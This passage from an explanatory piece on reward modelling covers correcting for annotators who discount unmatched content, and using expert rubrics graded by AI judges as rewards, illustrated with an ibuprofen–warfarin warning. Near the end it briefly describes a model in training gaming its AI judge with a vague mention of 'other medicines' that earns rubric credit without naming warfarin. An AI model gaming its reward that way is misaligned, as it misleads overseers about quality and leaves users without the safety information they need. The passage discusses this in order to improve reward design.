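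Ratings from pharmacists would reduce the second problem but not the first. An estimate from the "Safety notes" experiment is safer because people judge both responses side by side throughout, and ratings could be used to check it.

### Building the discount into the choice model

With an estimate of λ, a developer can train the reward model on the assumption that annotators discount unmatched content. Suppose the model assigns a value $v_c$ to each point or quality $c$ in a response. During training, it predicts the annotator's choice with

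$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \sum_{c \in A} m_c v_c - \sum_{c \in B} m_c v_c$$

where $m_c$ is 1 if $c$ has a counterpart in the other response and λ if it doesn't. When the model scores a response for use in training a language model, every $m_c$ is 1. The score is then just the sum of the values.

In the painkiller case, the training data imply that $0.4 \times v_{\text{warning}} = 0.6$, so the model learns a value of 1.5. Changing λ to 1 at the scoring stage is essential, because a model that only predicted annotators' choices would repeat their mistakes. Bower and Balzano's salient feature model similarly separates values from the way people compare options.

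This method needs a way to match the content of the two responses, such as the links between similar claims in the *DxHF* interface. If a program matched B's warfarin warning to A's advice about food, the model would treat the warning as having received full weight. The model would also need to account for differences among annotators, since some, such as pharmacists, probably discount less than others.

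A rough estimate of λ can still be useful. If the developer sets λ to 0.6 when the true figure is 0.4, the warning's corrected value is 1.0, which is closer to 1.5 than the uncorrected 0.6 and enough to put B ahead of A. Correcting a bias that doesn't exist is a greater danger. If annotators don't discount the warning at all, a correction with λ = 0.4 would give it two and a half times its proper weight.

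### Scoring responses against a rubric

Developers can avoid the comparison altogether by using a rubric as the reward. If $c_j$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j c_j(x,y)$$

For the ibuprofen question, a medical expert might give 3 points for a correct maximum dose, 3 for naming a dangerous drug interaction, 1 for advice about food and 1 for a layout that is easy to scan. Response A would get 5 points and Response B would get 7. The expert sets the weight of the interaction warning, so no annotator can discount it, and anyone who disagrees with the weight can see and change it.

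The outside information is the list of criteria, their weights and a reliable judge, and each can fail. The criteria can leave out part of what matters, as they did in Spangher and colleagues' study and in *JUDGMENTBENCH*. Crome is less exposed to this problem because it turns the criteria into extra training pairs and keeps the original preference data.

An AI judge usually decides whether a response meets each criterion. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Those judges gave overall preferences, and a specific yes-or-no question should leave less room for style. But Fox and colleagues found that AI judges also tend to overlook omissions. If a judge wrongly credited Response A with an interaction warning 30% of the time, B's average lead would shrink from 2 points to 1.1. During training, the language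 model could also learn to get credit from the judge by writing a vague sentence about "other medicines" without naming warfarin.

A combined reward could keep the ordinary reward model for qualities that are hard to write down and add rubric points for the few that experts can specify. But the two parts would overlap. The reward model already gives the warning 0.6, so a rubric that added the warning's full value of 1.5 would bring the total to 2.1. The rubric should add only 0.9, and to calculate this the developer has to know both the warning's full value and how much of it the reward model already gives.
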